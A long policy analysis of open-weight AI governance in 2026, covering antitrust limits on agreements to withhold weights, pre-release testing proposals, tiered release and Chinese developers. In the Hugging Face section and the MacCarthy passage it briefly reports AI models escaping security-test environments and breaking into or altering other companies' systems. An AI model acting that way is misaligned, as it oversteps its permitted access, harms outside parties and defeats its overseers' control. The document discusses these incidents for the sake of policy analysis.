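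Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code. The Chinese commentary on the letter makes this point, and argues that the signatories have replaced "transparent, therefore safe" with "testable, therefore safe" without saying so. Outsiders can test an open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed one, and can examine its internal workings, but they cannot find and correct the line that makes it help with an attack.

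A more important difference is who has to install the fix. People who run an open-source web server usually want the repaired version when someone finds a flaw, because the flaw exposes them to attack. Some never update, but most of the harm falls on them and their customers. When the flaw is that a model will help plan an attack, the person who most needs to install the fix is the attacker, who prefers the version without it.

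The analogy with open-source software therefore holds for flaws that hurt the model's own users. If researchers find that an open-weight model writes insecure code or leaks private data, businesses will gladly switch to a better version. The researchers' findings can also make later models safer. But the analogy fails for catastrophic misuse, because open-source software became secure through people replacing their vulnerable copies, which someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to do.

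### What the Hugging Face breach shows

A real incident the same month tested the claims about defenders and closed models. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of some of its models, with their refusals reduced, when the models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not identify the problem for about ten days, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). Commercial closed models refused on security grounds when Hugging Face asked them to analyse records of the attack, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Hugging Face instead used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* (2026).

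Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, and The Next Web calls the breach the alliance's founding story. The breach supports two of the letter's premises. A closed model failed in a way outsiders could not have foreseen, and a defender urgently needed a model it could run without a supplier's permission. Mishcon de Reya adds that security testers often have the same problem, even with written authorisation, because suppliers set their safeguards for ordinary customers.

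But GLM-5.2 was good enough for the investigation even though it was several months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. So the incident is a strong argument for keeping useful open-weight models available to defenders, but a weaker one for publishing the most capable models. Mishcon de Reya itself prefers tiered access, in which professionals get fewer restrictions in return for real accountability. Open weights would not have prevented the breach either, because it happened during a developer's internal testing, and a company that intended to publish the same model could have had the same accident.

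### Whom a ban would reach

Amodei and the signatories agree that Washington should not ban Chinese open-weight models. He makes the practical argument that a ban on business use would not stop attackers, and he is largely right. An American bank would obey the ban, but a criminal group could download the weights from a foreign site or get a copy from someone else. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* notes that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. A ban would hurt defenders more than attackers, because a company in Hugging Face's position could no longer use GLM-5.2.

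A ban on hosting would do slightly more. Few criminals own machines that can run Kimi K3, and a ban could stop American cloud companies from offering them a ready-to-use version. But criminals could still use foreign hosts, or rent ordinary computing power and install the model themselves.

Restrictions could also protect a model's users. Axios reports that some people close to the government wanted to draw attention to possible backdoors in Chinese models, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to control or exploit them. Keeping a model with a backdoor out of banks and power companies would protect those businesses, but this risk has little to do with criminals who use a model against others.

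Anthropic used similar reasoning in June, when the government's order led it to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company objected that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the capability that worried officials. According to The Next Web, the letter makes the same argument, that restricting one model takes a capability away only from people who obey the rules. The publication also suggests Anthropic could have answered that it wanted to keep selling a model it controlled and had not asked to publish the weights.

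That distinction is sound, but the comparison still applies. Anthropic's objection in June was a marginal-risk argument that took existing closed models as its baseline. Moonshot AI could make the same argument with existing open models as its baseline. To be consistent, Anthropic has to show that a particular publication adds substantially to what attackers already have. The tests it demands before release would at least be a way to find out.

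Techdirt also objects to Amodei's proposed crackdown on distillation. It argues that if tests catch dangerous models however they were built, the crackdown adds nothing to safety and only holds back cheaper competitors. This would be convincing if every developer had to pass the tests. But an American test cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China, and less distillation might leave that company with a weaker model to publish.

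### OpenAI's warning and its signature

OpenAI went from warning about powerful open-weight models to signing the letter in about three days. Its public statements are consistent, because a company can support a national framework for such models and still oppose premature restrictions. Before the letter appeared, a spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" and that they showed "the need for a coherent national framework". The framework would let the United States evaluate new models quickly, manage their risks and give cyber defenders the most powerful tools.

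OpenAI had not explained what the framework would do when it signed the letter, and the answer could change once it does. If the government only evaluated models and published the results, the framework would not conflict with the letter. If the government could stop a company from releasing a model that did badly, OpenAI would be supporting a restriction that some other signatories might well call premature.

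Reports about what OpenAI did in private are harder to reconcile with its signature. The New York Times reported, according to The Decoder, that OpenAI and Anthropic both cited national security in pushing for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. OpenAI responded that open and closed models both have a role, and Anthropic declined to comment. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he had not been involved in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, though his statement does not cover his colleagues. He also said that "having more models is a good thing" (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*).

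If the New York Times is right, OpenAI asked for limits and then signed a letter against them. Anthropic's conduct would be easier to reconcile with its public position, because Amodei denies only that the company sought a ban on open weights, and he openly supports action against Chinese developers on chips and distillation.

Public pressure probably influenced OpenAI's decision to sign. According to Techdirt, the absence of OpenAI and Google quickly became the focus of coverage, which led both to reconsider. OpenAI has still discouraged the use of Chinese models since signing. In October its finance chief, Sarah Friar, advised companies to prefer Western models for cyber security, according to Global Times' *OpenAI CFO’s claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state-run newspaper, but it attributes the remark to Bloomberg. Friar was advising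 customers rather than requesting a law, and the letter contains no promises that her advice could break.

### Where the disagreement lies

Anthropic and the letter's signatories disagree about less than the public quarrel suggested. Neither side wants to ban open-weight models as a category, although David Sacks wrote that the entire industry except Anthropic had come out in favour of open-source AI. Both sides agree that ordinary open-weight models are valuable, that nobody can recall weights after publication, and that unlawful distillation calls for targeted measures.

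They disagree largely over the factual question of whether publishing a very capable model helps attackers or defenders more. The answer may differ between fields. In cyber security, companies are gathering evidence by comparing how fast defenders find and fix flaws with how fast attackers exploit them. In biology, researchers can study how much models help novices with harmless laboratory work, and governments can rehearse their response to an outbreak. Nobody can ethically run the full experiment, so some uncertainty will remain.

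The two sides also differ on what to do before the evidence is in, which is partly a matter of judgement. The signatories want protections to follow demonstrated harm, while Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for a test is a burden, particularly for a small developer, but it still allows a later release, which cannot be undone once it happens. That irreversibility is a good reason to test first when a model might substantially help someone make a biological weapon, even though Amodei has not shown that attackers would win.

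## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to withhold weights

If Anthropic and the letter's signatories settled their argument about testing, they might want to agree not to publish models that fail. Such a deal could be illegal, because American antitrust law, which protects competition between companies, restricts agreements among competitors about what they will and won't sell. In September 2026 Amodei asked for an exemption so that developers could slow down together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

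### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover most business contracts, so courts ban only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", without considering the companies' reasons. Agreements to fix prices or limit output fall into this group because they rarely do anything except hurt customers.

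An agreement not to release a product closely resembles a limit on output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) makes this argument about a coordinated pause in AI development. Legal commentary has focused on pauses and joint safety research, and no court appears to have ruled on an agreement to withhold weights. Applying Felstead's argument to such an agreement extends it to a case that differs in important ways.

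An agreement to withhold weights is a narrower restraint than a pause, because developers can keep training models and selling access to them. But a judge might find it closer to an ordinary cartel, because it can protect the participants' revenue, while a pause costs all of them revenue. In the earlier pricing example, an open release let customers pay $5 per million tokens instead of $10. If the developers agreed to prevent that release, customers would overpay by $500 million on 100 trillion tokens. Successful private plaintiffs in antitrust cases collect three times their losses, so the companies could owe $1.5 billion.

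Courts sometimes decline to condemn an unusual agreement automatically. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites a 1984 case about limits on televised college football. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because sports leagues cannot exist without some agreements among competitors, but it still struck down the limits. AI companies can exist without an agreement on weights, so they would have to argue that their situation is too new to be condemned automatically.

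### Why safety is an uncertain defence

Under the rule of reason the companies could at least try to justify their agreement, but a court might not accept safety as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that competing on price would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public.

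AI developers could reply that they object to one dangerous product, not to competition in general. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not party to any sale. But the nature of that harm also weakens the developers' case under the rule of reason, because the court weighs effects on competition, and preventing a pandemic isn't one of them. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that the 1978 decision may forbid courts to weigh such a benefit at all, and fears that advocates of other fashionable causes would soon claim the same treatment.

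A more promising argument is that buyers want safe products and a shared standard helps companies supply them. This argument works well when the buyers are the ones harmed, as when a model leaks its customers' data, but it is weak for catastrophic misuse, where the buyer is seldom the victim and may want the dangerous version.

### Four ways to cooperate

The legal risk depends heavily on what the developers do. The last column of the table shows where the analysis goes beyond what lawyers have written.

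| What developers do | Likely treatment | Risk | Source of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each separately follows a published standard | Section 1 doesn't apply without an agreement | Lowest | Extended from commentary on voluntary pauses |
| They share safety test results | Rule of reason | Low, if they leave out commercial plans | Commentary on joint safety research |
| They adopt a common test | Rule of reason | Low, unless the test shuts out rivals | Commentary on setting standards |
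| They promise one another not to publish weights above a threshold | Possibly illegal per se | High | Extended from commentary on pausing agreements |

Following a standard separately is safest because each company makes its own decision. If Meta reads a published threshold and keeps its next model closed, it has not made an agreement with competitors, even if it expects them to do the same. Private assurances are more dangerous. If an executive phones a competitor to ask whether it will hold back too, the call may turn two separate decisions into an agreement, which a court can infer from circumstantial evidence. Public offers also carry some risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against companies that used calls with investors to invite competitors to raise prices, and an offer such as "we will withhold our weights if others do" has a similar form.

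The Seoul commitments are probably near the safe end, because each company set its own threshold.

Competitors can share test results at fairly low legal risk if they share only what safety requires. A competitor gains little commercially from learning that a model helps novices grow a virus, but a good deal from learning its release date and price. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, using only models already on the market. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, but it would also show each company what the other was about to sell. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) suggests that legal caution may explain why they tested only released models.

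Developers can agree on a common test for a danger and leave each company to decide what to do about the result. The Frontier Model Forum's threshold for biological risk works this way. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures and standards bodies. Those that notify the government can also limit damages to the actual loss. The Act could cover joint testing, but it excludes agreements that restrict how a participant distributes its products, so it would not protect an agreement to withhold weights.

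A binding promise to withhold weights is the most useful option but carries the most legal risk. Felstead observes that the features that make a pause work, such as verification and penalties for cheating, also prove that an agreement exists. The same should hold for weights, since a plaintiff could present those clauses as evidence.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a way to reduce this legal risk when developers coordinate pauses. Each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor and stops work if the auditor finds a dangerous capability in any participant's model. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's work. A similar scheme for weights could require each developer to withhold only its own failing models. That would probably be legally safer, although a court could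 still find that the contracts amounted to a common plan.

### When sellers of closed models set the rule

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed not to publish the weights of their strongest models, the agreement would do little to harm customers or benefit the public, because they already keep those models closed. The legal risk is greater when an agreement also burdens companies that publish weights, as it would if several cloud companies agreed to host only models that pass a test written by closed developers.

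Project Glasswing has already drawn a similar objection. Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, warns that Anthropic's decision to share Mythos Preview with selected companies could count as a joint refusal to deal with their competitors. Google could secure its browser with the model while smaller rivals could not. Singh's argument is about access to a closed model, but it seems reasonable to extend it to a hosting ban, since a developer shut out of the main cloud services would lose many of its customers.

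A dispute about electrical wiring is an even closer parallel. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects wires in buildings, feared competition from plastic. In 1980 they packed a meeting of the private association that writes America's model electrical code with people recruited to vote against plastic conduit. They said plastic was a fire hazard, and some may have believed it. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel conduit makers could be liable under antitrust law.

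A test that gives credit only for monitoring and account bans would resemble that vote, because no open-weight model could pass. Developers could much more easily defend a test that measures how much a retrained open model or a jailbroken closed model helps an attacker, even if open models failed it more often. Their position would be stronger if companies that publish weights helped write the test and an independent body ran it.

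### Why competitors may lobby together

The critics who allege regulatory capture object mostly to lobbying, which antitrust law largely permits. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of railways that had campaigned together for laws to hurt the trucking industry. The court held that the Sherman Act does not prohibit people from asking the government to act, even if they want to ruin a competitor. The Constitution protects the right to petition, and lawmakers need to hear from the businesses they regulate. If lawmakers then restrict competition, the decision is theirs and voters can hold them responsible for it.

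The companies behind the July letter could therefore campaign jointly, and closed developers could jointly ask Congress to forbid the publication of dangerous models. If Congress passed such a law, each developer could withhold its weights without antitrust risk, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. A private agreement to withhold weights would have the same effect on customers, but no public official would have approved it.

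The protection did not cover the conduit makers, because they had lobbied a private association. In 1990, the Supreme Court decided that it also did not cover a group of lawyers in Washington, DC, who refused to take new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. By the same logic, developers may jointly ask Congress for a rule on weights, but they may not agree to withhold weights until they get one.

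### The 2026 inquiry and the proposed safe harbours

The FTC and the Justice Department, which both enforce antitrust law, withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024 without replacing them. In February 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into new guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, asked them for a safe harbour for work on AI safety and security, meaning a promise not to challenge conduct of that kind. It also endorsed advice from Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, to exclude "naked" agreements on output, which are those unconnected to any productive joint project. Such a safe harbour would protect shared tests but might not cover an agreement to withhold weights.

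The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and they appear to have issued nothing new by early December. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar view within the administration, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Most of the experts whom the Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed an exemption but saw some value in guidance. Guidance would not stop lawsuits by customers or state governments.

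The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would go further by exempting agreements on "delaying or otherwise limiting the release" of AI to reduce certain dangers, including help with biological and cyber weapons. That wording seems to cover a promise to withhold weights, though the bill does not mention open-weight models. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand and, if sued, prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. Closed developers that stood to gain customers from the agreement could find that hard to prove. The government could also ask a court to block an agreement likely to increase the overall danger, for example by depriving defenders of models they need.

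The sponsors' summary, from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), lists price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets as still illegal. In the bill itself, that prohibition applies only to sharing information and assistance. For agreements to delay or limit a release, the requirement that they serve only a security purpose would have to prevent those abuses. This gap is worth closing, because closed developers could do the most harm to open ones by jointly limiting releases.

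Senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). No exemption appears to have become law by early December.

### The position in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", and an agreement to withhold weights could well fit that description. The article allows an exception if an agreement promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place.

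European law has no exact equivalent of the American per se rule, because companies can try to justify any agreement. But they must meet all four conditions, and a joint ban would fail if separate decisions or a common test could achieve the same safety. EU regulators may also not be receptive to a ban, since the EU's top competition official has argued that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

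### Fear of the law and lack of will

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* calls antitrust fears a central reason developers do not cooperate more. Its best evidence is testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. He said that members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all. The members all want to stop others from copying their models, so a lack of will hardly explains their caution. The article was written by people who helped develop the proposal behind the July bill, but it concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also get in the way.

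The same explanation is much less convincing for weights. Any developer can lawfully adopt a strict threshold on its own, but most of those that publish leading models have not kept a model closed for more than a few weeks. Developers that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department to review a proposed agreement. Such reviews often take months, but Singh notes that the department answered medical suppliers quickly during the Covid pandemic. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A joint request from Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic for review of a promise to withhold weights would be good evidence that only the law was stopping them.

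The law still matters because a developer may be willing to withhold weights only if it knows that its competitors will too, and asking them is legally risky. An exemption would probably lead to more sharing of test results and warnings fairly soon. It would lead to an agreement on weights only if the companies that profit from publishing them also wanted one. Google's endorsement of the bill, published by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026), mentions threat intelligence, standards and benchmarks but not limits on releases.

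## One rule for open and closed models, and whether Chinese developers would join

A law that bound every developer would avoid the antitrust problem. The leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all favour some version of a rule that outsiders must test the most capable models before release. The leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind say explicitly that it should cover both open-weight and closed models. But most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and their developers can publish them without the US government's approval.

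### Three versions of the same test

According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in June 2026 that the US government supervise AI roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration supervises aviation. In his July reply to the open letter, he wrote that the tests should be mandatory and should cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment (whether a model reliably does what its developers intend). He did not specify a capability score above which a model would need testing.

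Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a more detailed plan that month. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. It would work like this:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and the scores that make a model "Frontier-class".
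2. A developer with such a model hands it over up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first.
3. The body tests it with federal agencies and national laboratories, looking for dangerous skills in fields such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception.
4. Once the method has proved reliable, a model has to pass before anyone can deploy it in the American market.
5. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical vulnerabilities.

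Industry would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, would also supervise the new body. Developers would help write the early tests, but Hassabis wants the body to write its own later and keep them secret so that companies cannot train their models to pass them.

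OpenAI's version is the least specific. Peers's *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the Hassabis plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all want outside scrutiny before release and a body that can limit access to systems it considers too dangerous. In September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

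| | Anthropic | Hassabis | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | "Sufficiently capable" ones | Those above set benchmark scores | Frontier models |
| Who tests | Outside testers, under a regulator like the aviation agency | An industry-funded body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Outside testers, under a body that sets standards |
| After a failure | The regulator could limit access | Eventually, no deployment in the US market | The body could limit access |
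| Who is exempt | Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities | The same | Unclear |

In *Import AI 465*, Clark sees an industry consensus emerging and calls Anthropic's proposals "somewhat toothier" than the Hassabis plan. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but the description seems fair because Amodei wants compulsory tests from the start.

The Hassabis threshold could let many open-weight models escape testing, because they usually trail the leaders by some months and the body would regularly update its benchmarks to keep pace with AI. Suppose that in spring the best models score 65 and the body tests anything above 60. By autumn the best models score 85, and the body raises the threshold to 75. An open-weight model that scores 70 then needs no test, although it is more capable than any model that existed in spring. A fixed level of danger, such as meaningful help to a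 novice with a biological weapon, would be a safer trigger for testing than a model's rank.

Thirty days is a realistic period for a serious test, since SecureBio needed about three weeks to test GPT-6.2 Astra. But Z.ai and Moonshot AI each published the weights of their latest flagship models less than 15 days after first giving outsiders access to them.

### Why the same words can demand more of an open model

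A test that gives credit for filters favours closed models. Testing every model without its safeguards would remove that advantage, but closed models that are reasonably safe in practice would then fail.

The last step of the Hassabis plan also treats open and closed models differently, because only a closed model's developer can fix what the testers missed. Testers should therefore require an open-weight model to stay further below the danger level, even though this puts a heavier burden on its developer.

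Other burdens would fall more heavily on open models. People have made more than 100,000 altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). If each altered copy of a Frontier-class model counted as a new model, a hobbyist who improved its Swahili would need a pass. But exempting all altered copies would let someone add virology training to an approved model and publish the result untested. Closed models seldom raise this problem, because customers' versions stay on the developer's machines. A sensible compromise would be to test an altered copy only if its maker trained it in a dangerous field or made it much more capable overall.

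A ban on deployment also affects different people depending on whether a model is open or closed. OpenAI deploys its own models, so it would have to get them passed itself. Moonshot AI can post a model's weights online and leave deployment to cloud companies and hospitals, which would then have to check whether the model had passed.

For now, American practice errs in the other direction. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, notes that the government's voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered another company's systems after it got onto the internet during a security test, because a contractor had set up the test wrongly. Meta was by then planning to publish the weights of the model's successor, and publishing a model does not make such behaviour less likely.

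Testers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is a better reply than MacCarthy's to people who object that testing such a model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy replies that fine-tuning can defeat a closed model's safeguards too, which is true, but removing safeguards is much easier with the weights in hand.

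### Release by tiers

A pass-or-fail rule is a crude way to judge a model that would help both vaccine researchers and terrorists. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose matching how openly a model is released to the evidence that it is safe. Anyone could still download most models. If a model was above the danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download the weights, much as scientists apply for genetic data from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without holding the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these forms of access.

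The scheme has no numerical thresholds, so the following example supplies one. Suppose that 10% of novices can complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task using the internet alone, and that a developer may publish a model only if a copy retrained for harm raises this share by less than five percentage points. A company takes an imaginary model, Heron, through the tiers:

- With Heron 1, 12% of novices succeed. The company publishes the weights.
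- With Heron 2, 24% succeed. The company lets a few vetted laboratories download the weights and offers other researchers a sandbox.
- The company then trains a version of Heron 2 without virology papers. With that version 13% succeed, and the company publishes it.
- With Heron 3, 40% succeed, and 30% do so even with the filtered version. The company publishes neither. It offers a sandbox if it can make one secure enough, and otherwise keeps the model to itself.

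Downloads for vetted researchers are the weakest tier, because a single leak makes the model available to everyone. Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked online about a week later. A sandbox is much safer for a model like Heron 2, but it costs money to run and rules out some research. Özcan and colleagues accept that developers would have to pay for such arrangements.

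Tiers also protect people only if competitors use the same thresholds. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should publish an advanced model's weights. They contrast Anthropic, which restricted Claude Opus 4 partly because it might help with weapons, with DeepSeek, whose open-weight R1 did better on general benchmarks at the time. As they acknowledge, general benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but nobody had applied the same test to both models. The leading developers still have not agreed on a standard, though Meta's rules, the Frontier Model Forum's biological threshold and the framework that Z.ai helped to write are all candidates.

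### What Chinese developers promise and publish

Chinese companies have made some of the same promises as Western ones. Z.ai joined the Seoul commitments in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Their promises included attacking their own models to find dangers and being more open about what the models can do. The commitments set no level of danger at which a company must keep a model's weights private.

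China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee revised in September 2025, lists help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks of AI, and warns that open-source models could make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. The framework is not binding. China's binding 2023 rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues find that they deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights.

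What the four main developers publish about safety varies:

- **Z.ai** gave a safety reason for the staged release of GLM-5.3 and co-wrote a detailed risk framework with Concordia AI.
- **Moonshot AI** published the effect of removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. It said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do, according to Constantin. By its own count, the model exploited fewer software flaws than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7% of the tasks to Kimi's 81%.
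- **DeepSeek** included safety tests in its 2025 paper on R1 in *Nature*. It rated the model itself as moderately safe and the model combined with its risk-control system as considerably safer. People who download the weights can leave that system out.
- **Alibaba** has published filters, called Qwen3Guard, that others can run alongside a model.

None of this is equivalent to OpenAI's worst-case testing of gpt-oss.

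The delay before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights was probably not a safety precaution. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model on 23 October and promised the full weights by 4 November. TechNode reported their release on 5 November. The company does not appear to have given a safety reason for the wait. It had finished its stated precaution, filtering the training data, before the launch. It also named the deadline in advance, which suggests that publication did not depend on what anyone found in the meantime. Kimi K3 followed almost the same timetable: it launched on 16 July, and its weights came out on 27 July, a day early. A short period of exclusive sales would explain both intervals, although outside testers made good use of the first.

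### Export controls

If Chinese developers stay outside an agreement, the American government could try to control the movement of weights across borders. In January 2025 it issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted published weights, since American export law generally does not control public information. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang conclude that the government has no legal tool for controlling published weights.

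According to Lawfare, the order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was the first American export control on an AI model rather than on the chips used to train it. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the next day under a licence that lets almost anyone use it. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the controls were hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Export controls on models therefore work best against companies that are already the easiest to supervise.

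Congress could require American companies to get a licence before publishing dangerous weights, but courts might object because the First Amendment protects publication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one, because a company needs them before it has any weights to publish. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. Yet Chinese open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months on most tests, so the shortage has slowed their developers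 without stopping them. The shortage also gives them a reason to publish weights, because they lack the chips to serve every customer themselves and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a model whose weights are public.

### Hosting platforms and cloud companies

Washington has more power over the companies that distribute models. MacCarthy proposes restricting any model that fails a safety test, rather than Chinese models as such. Hugging Face would have to remove a model that failed, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have to stop running it.

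MacCarthy compares this to gun control, which saves lives even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison is too generous, because a gun can arm only one person at a time, while anyone can copy a model file for free. Alibaba also runs its own model repository, ModelScope, which an American ban would not close. A hosting rule would probably stop some casual misuse but do little against a well-funded group.

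The rule may be most valuable as leverage over Chinese developers. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI and Alibaba now ask outside hosts for a share of their revenue. A developer that lost every American host would lose income as well as users, which gives it a reason to submit a model for testing. MacCarthy argues that by exempting open-weight models from review, the United States gives up this leverage before talks with China begin.

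A rule of this kind is credible only if American models can fail too. Chinese companies would have little reason to trust a test written and paid for by their competitors, and ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* says it is unclear why China would listen to an American standards body. Chinese testers could run the same published method on the same models, which would at least make any disagreement between the two sets of results visible.

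### Why Beijing might agree

The Chinese government, unlike Washington, can stop Chinese companies from publishing models. Officials allowed the releases of DeepSeek's V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so Webster infers that they did not consider the risk from any of them unacceptable.

Chinese developers could change their minds about cooperating on biological risks. A pandemic would reach China wherever it began, and open weights help terrorists in any country. Amodei expects little cooperation with China in general, but he wrote in Anthropic's July statement that effective testing would have to include the Chinese Communist Party, and that limited cooperation against biological weapons might be possible because it is in China's interest too. China would also suffer if a Chinese model contributed to a catastrophe, and Webster points to the recriminations over Covid as a precedent.

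Some Chinese scholars already want limits on which models can be published. Huang Li, whose research has state funding, proposes a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone work out how to make the components of a biological or chemical weapon. At a roundtable organised by China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would register ordinary open-source technology with the government, submit frontier technology to a security assessment and export controls, and in principle not publish technology central to national security. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining similar ideas to the public.

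The Ministry of Commerce has also discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Trivium China Podcast describes Beijing as moving to restrict the spread of its open models abroad, and Washington as moving to restrict their entry into the United States. President Xi Jinping's call in July to encourage open source does not rule out limits by Beijing. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* points out that the Chinese term is vague enough to let the government close some models, and in the same speech Xi asked for stronger measures against loss of control.

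### Why it might not

Chen's tiers resemble those of Özcan and colleagues but sort technology largely by its importance to the state, not by how much it would help an attacker. At the ministry's meetings, officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. A government worried about losing its lead could block the export of an advanced chip-design model and allow the export of a model with dangerous knowledge of viruses. Such restrictions might still reduce misuse, though they wouldn't be designed to.

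Publication also benefits the Chinese government. Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces can run open-weight models offline, without a foreign supplier that could cut them off. Free models win goodwill in developing countries, where China is building influence through a new World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. Officials who want to keep these benefits could respond to a biological scare by requiring filtered training data instead of banning publication, as Webster notes. Filtering might be enough if they also tested whether retraining could undo it.

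An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the most advanced models changes little, because hardly anyone has the computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten China. This argument is reasonable for mass cyberattacks but poor for biology, where one group with one rented copy might be enough to pose a threat.

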